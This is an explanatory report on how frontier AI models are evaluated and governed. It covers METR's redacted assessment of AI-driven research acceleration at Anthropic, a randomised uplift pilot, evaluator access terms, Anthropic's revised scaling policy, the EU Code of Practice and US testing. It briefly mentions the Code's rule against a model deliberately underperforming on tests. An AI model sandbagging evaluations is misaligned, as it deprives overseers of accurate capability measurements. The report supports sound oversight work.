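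Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers can examine the index trend and argue about how to draw the line, as dprkay did, but METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are redacted, as Cotra notes, so readers have to trust its judgement on that. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Someone who saw all the evidence might therefore still disagree with METR's conclusion.

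**What follows if METR is right.** Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he thinks the assessment strongly supports the conclusion that AI will soon be able to do all AI research. He thinks it only moderately supports the conclusion that progress will then keep accelerating even without more computing power, because that depends on how much research labour each gain in capability adds and how much further progress that labour produces.

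### A randomised pilot with two models

Surveys ask people to guess how fast they would have worked without a model. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May, respondents' median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR saw reasons to doubt answers that high. An experiment doesn't need these guesses because it compares people who have different tools.

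METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a research note by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, describes a pilot of such an experiment. METR randomly assigned participants to either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them all to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster. Each person could spend eight hours of active work on the task.

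The people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the people using Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight:

speed-up = 8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8

Random assignment is the main strength of this design. In everyday use, the most eager or skilled people may adopt the newest model first, and their ability could be mistaken for the model's effect. The fixed task also helps, because people with a better model often choose more ambitious projects, which makes their ordinary output hard to compare.

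The 1.8-times result compares two models and does not show how fast people would have worked with no AI. It also counts only active human time. If Fable 5 worked alone for longer between instructions, a participant could save hours of attention while the project took just as many days. The result therefore does not establish that Fable 5 makes researchers 1.8 times as productive in general.

The task also favours current models, because the script's running time gives a clear score after every change. The gain could be much smaller on a task such as designing an evaluation. METR describes its notes as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its research posts, so the pilot is stronger evidence for the method than for the 1.8 figure.

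Even if the 1.8-fold gain in labour applied to all of Anthropic's research, it would speed up overall progress by only about 12% with the elasticity implied by Anthropic's April estimate, or about 19% with the one implied by Cotra's tenfold figure. A single improvement between two models four months apart is therefore compatible with both METR's estimate and lower ones. To test its estimate directly, METR would need to include a group without AI and tasks that require more judgement.

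### Access to the companies and control over the text

METR depends on AI companies for most of this evidence. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and it states that these companies have given it access to models and let it use them for free. METR evaluated Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 before their release under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic.

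The two largest developers gave outsiders more access in the autumn. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. In mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

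The terms differ in how much the company can change:

| Work | What evaluators could use | What the company may do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | Model access and some internal information | Review and approve it |
| Pre-release evaluations of Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | Model access and information from Anthropic | Review and edit the summary, which METR then signs off |
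| Acceleration assessment at Anthropic | Internal research data and staff interviews | Redact any non-public information |
| Embedded METR staff at Anthropic | Access like an employee's | Require narrow redactions, but not veto a report |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Access within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Readers can judge Anthropic's use of a right to redact more easily than its use of a right to edit. METR approved the final text of its Claude evaluations, so Anthropic could not make METR endorse a conclusion it rejected, but readers of the finished summary cannot see which sentences changed. In the acceleration assessment, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, so readers know where the public argument is incomplete.

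Giving evaluators more access does not necessarily produce more public evidence. A company's competitors would most like to have the data that best show how quickly it is improving its models. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to redact the strongest evidence, even if it has nothing embarrassing to hide. A rule that allows it to redact confidential information would also let it remove embarrassing evidence that happened to be confidential, and only the evaluators would know which kind had been removed.

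A second group with the same access as METR could check its reasoning without publishing the secrets. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI has four groups, but they can check one another only where their agreed scopes overlap. Mowshowitz preferred a route that does not depend on the companies' consent, and supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He also thought legislators should read the full report.

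## What laws and company safety policies require of an evaluation

Outsiders see only what a company has promised to publish or what a law requires it to hand over, unless Congress issues a subpoena. Anthropic rewrote its promises in February 2026, six weeks before it published the system card for Mythos Preview.

### Anthropic's move from safety levels to risk reports

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, if a model passed a certain level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version built on such if-then commitments, still committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

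The earliest rules on testing were specific enough that a company could tell when it had broken them. In a review of its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic admitted that one round of evaluations was three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026).

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with a requirement to argue that each model was sufficiently far below the thresholds, because its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. If Anthropic could not make that argument, including when results were inconclusive, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

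That duty became hard to meet. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher, but wrote that ruling out that ability required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of its safety policy.

In explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, and that the science of evaluation could not settle the doubtful cases. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

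Anthropic's other reason was its belief that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful competitors, and that Anthropic could not afford the strongest safeguards by itself. It therefore turned some of its old commitments into recommendations for the whole industry.

Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic does not specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months with its evidence, its reasoning and an overall assessment of risk. It must give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees.

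In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. The policy makes an outside review automatic only if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the redactions are so heavy that readers cannot properly assess the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and its officers, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the redactions are that heavy. Since late April, the Trust has also been able to request a review in other cases, though that review may be private.

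Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favourably. The old policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. The policy also gave the company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They thought it better for Anthropic to state honestly what it would do than to make a promise it was unlikely to keep.

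The old commitment was harder to check than it looked, because outsiders could not confirm Anthropic's argument that a model was below a threshold, and the company never clearly defined its higher safety levels. Anthropic has since dropped its default for inconclusive results. If it cannot exclude a capability now, it must explain its judgement but may carry on. This matters little for known chemical and biological weapons, because Anthropic applies the safeguards whenever it is unsure, but much more for automated research, where the tests that once excluded the capability have saturated.

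Anthropic has also kept changing the thresholds. It reworded the one for automated research in April, five days before the Mythos Preview card, and again in July. A model still crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research staff at competitive cost. The alternative route, dramatic acceleration, now requires AI progress at double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three model generations, in each case without significant help from AI. The policy gives an example. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale, and a doubled rate would be:

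(3 × 3)² = 81-fold in a year

Automation then only has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend has to look likely to accelerate further. Uncertainty about the cause therefore doesn't prevent a crossing, but uncertainty about whether the pace has doubled can. METR's autumn estimate put the pace at Anthropic between 1.3 and 3 times the old rate, which leaves open whether it has doubled. If Anthropic declared the threshold crossed, it would have to send any heavily redacted Risk Report to an outside reviewer who could publish criticisms. The new policy therefore still gives Anthropic a reason not to declare a crossing, though a weaker one than before.

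OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both taken precautions when tests were inconclusive. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with the safeguards it requires at its High threshold for biological risk, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its danger levels. When Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, the company tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards, but did not conclude that the model had reached the danger level.

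An alert threshold works only while tests can distinguish the alert level from the danger level. OpenAI's approach works without such a test but depends on safeguards that already exist. If no safeguard can contain a capability, the equivalent precaution would be to withhold the model.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most advanced general-purpose models for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Companies can meet this duty by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Regulators will presume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

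The safety and security chapter, which appears in full on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, has the most detailed rules on testing of any text discussed here. It requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test itself, which requires large enough samples, test questions kept out of the training data, and careful reading of what the model did. SWE-bench Pro, with about 30% of its tasks broken, would have trouble meeting this standard. External validity means the result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test. Critics of METR's time horizons dispute that they meet this second standard.

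Companies must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. They have to match the effort that a relevant attacker would make and the tools that customers are likely to connect to the model. They must also minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms.

Testing teams need a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineers to fix faults that lower scores. They also need time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, though not as a strict minimum. METR had ten with each of the two Claude models released in September.

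Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model, with similar access and time. A company may go without them if it searched early and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts and results without their permission. This rule covers only tests of systemic risk, so it would prevent a dispute over retention of a secret set of hacking or biology tasks, but it would not have settled ARC Prize's dispute with Anthropic over 30-day retention.

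The Code has no rule for the case where every available test is too easy. It requires evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art", and a company could meet that standard with the best existing tests even if its model passed them all. Other clauses partly address this. For each main risk, the company must define measurable levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must add a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments, and it may proceed only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. Uncertainty should therefore count against release, which is stricter than Anthropic's policy. But each company chooses its own levels and margin.

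Saturation also creates a loophole. A company can skip the independent evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which it shows partly by demonstrating that the new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks. If those benchmarks are saturated, a much stronger model could pass this check. The Code closes most of the loophole by also requiring that the company know of no other difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. Regulators would still have to notice if a company relied on benchmarks that were too saturated to show a difference.

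These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Anthropic released Mythos Preview and Fable 5 before the Commission gained these powers, and Fable 5.1 afterwards, in September.

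The experts who led the drafting warned that enforcement would require many more technical staff. They supported a proposal to expand the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people, and pointed to the UK's AISI, which had recruited researchers from the leading companies by paying salaries that were unusually high for government. Without such staff, the Commission would struggle to tell a good argument for a safety margin from a bad one.

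### Voluntary testing in the United States

The US federal government relies on voluntary testing. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes as his administration's first direct engagement with testing advanced models before release. The order provides for classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a period in which the government can review a model before its release. It also requires agencies to prioritize prosecuting AI-enabled cyberattacks (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*).

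The deadline for new testing standards was 1 August, two months after the order. AISI needed five months to build its Zero Energy range, so two months is more realistic for adopting existing tests than for building harder ones.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, already evaluates unreleased models under voluntary agreements, focusing on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm. The firm suggests that testing under the order may build on this work. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements* (2026) records that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May.

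Unlike public testers, government testers who use classified benchmarks can write tasks close to a real attack without publishing instructions for it. The questions are also unlikely to end up in training data. But outsiders cannot check the tasks for mistakes. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro because its tasks were public, whereas a faulty classified task might go unnoticed for years. A developer that passed the review also could not show the public what its model had been unable to do.

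Participation is voluntary, but the government can stop a release by other means. It forced the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after the president signed the order.

### Laws that select models by training compute

A law that requires evaluations has to define which models it covers. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26. Lawmakers like this measure because a company can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

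Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, so a state law that covers models based only on compute can miss some of the most capable models on the market. The EU's lower threshold, 10^25 operations, has the opposite problem of covering too many models. The Code's drafters assumed that its rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years.

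Better algorithms make any fixed threshold worse over time. If efficiency triples every year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, then a capability that first took 10^26 operations would take, two years later:

10^26 / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

A few weeks after that, it would fall below the EU's threshold as well.

The drafters urged the Commission to update the threshold, let companies contest it quickly, and consider measures of capability. Capability is difficult to measure, but choosing which models to examine takes less precision than judging whether one is dangerous. An index with an error of a few points could still identify the ten or twenty strongest models. Compute could remain an early trigger for testing, since it is known before any test begins.

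### How the Mythos Preview evaluation measures up

Anthropic has signed the EU's Code, which is detailed enough to apply to a real evaluation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) applied the Code's elicitation clause to eight companies' evaluations, looking for adjustments such as looser token limits in hacking tests. The table below applies the main clauses to what Anthropic published about Mythos Preview.

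| Requirement | What Anthropic published | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable methods, including open-ended testing | Automated tests, expert red teaming and trials with people | Met |
| Internal validity | Checks of every research-task transcript, but only 12 people using the model in the virology trial | Partly met |
| External validity | An acknowledgement that a good protocol may still fail in the laboratory, but research tasks that stop at 40 hours of work | Partly met |
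| Reproducibility | Methods and scores, but mostly private benchmarks in the capability index | Not met in public |
| Strong elicitation | Safeguards removed and prompts refined in biology, but only the standard harness for the kernel task | Partly met |
| About 20 business days | No time given for most tests | Cannot be judged |
| Independent evaluators | Tests by METR, Epoch AI and government bodies | Met, but the terms of access are unclear |
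| A measurable level not yet reached | Thresholds for new weapons and automated research | Met for weapons, doubtful for research |
| Safety margin | No margin stated for automated research | Cannot be judged |

The Code requires companies to send the EU's AI Office a report that is separate from the public card. That report includes at least five random samples of the model's work from each relevant test and a full account of the safety margin. The public gets a summary, so Anthropic may have met some of the doubtful requirements in private. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so lawyers could argue about whether it had placed the model on the EU market.

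Anthropic's record on elicitation is mixed. In biology, it reported the highest score from several snapshots, which is cautious when the aim is to rule out a danger. But it had already found that an experimental harness more than doubled Opus 4.6's speed-up on the kernel task, and it published no result for Mythos Preview with that harness. It also discovered that a bug in its research tests had limited models to 200,000 tokens of text at a time, even models that could handle a million. Anthropic re-ran the tests for Opus 4.6 and found that its earlier conclusions still held.

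About 30 working days passed between the start of internal use and the card's publication, enough for a 20-day test if it began promptly. However, the outside testers who set the machine learning problem with five insights said their time was severely limited, so at least one evaluation probably had too little time.

The requirement for a measurable level is the hardest to meet. For new biological weapons, Anthropic set a measurable level and its expert ratings fell below it, though the ratings were themselves judgements. For automated research, the April decision rested mainly on one officer's view of how staff used the model, and no score would have reversed it. Anthropic came closer to the Code's requirement in August, when it committed to the 85% mark on CoBench.
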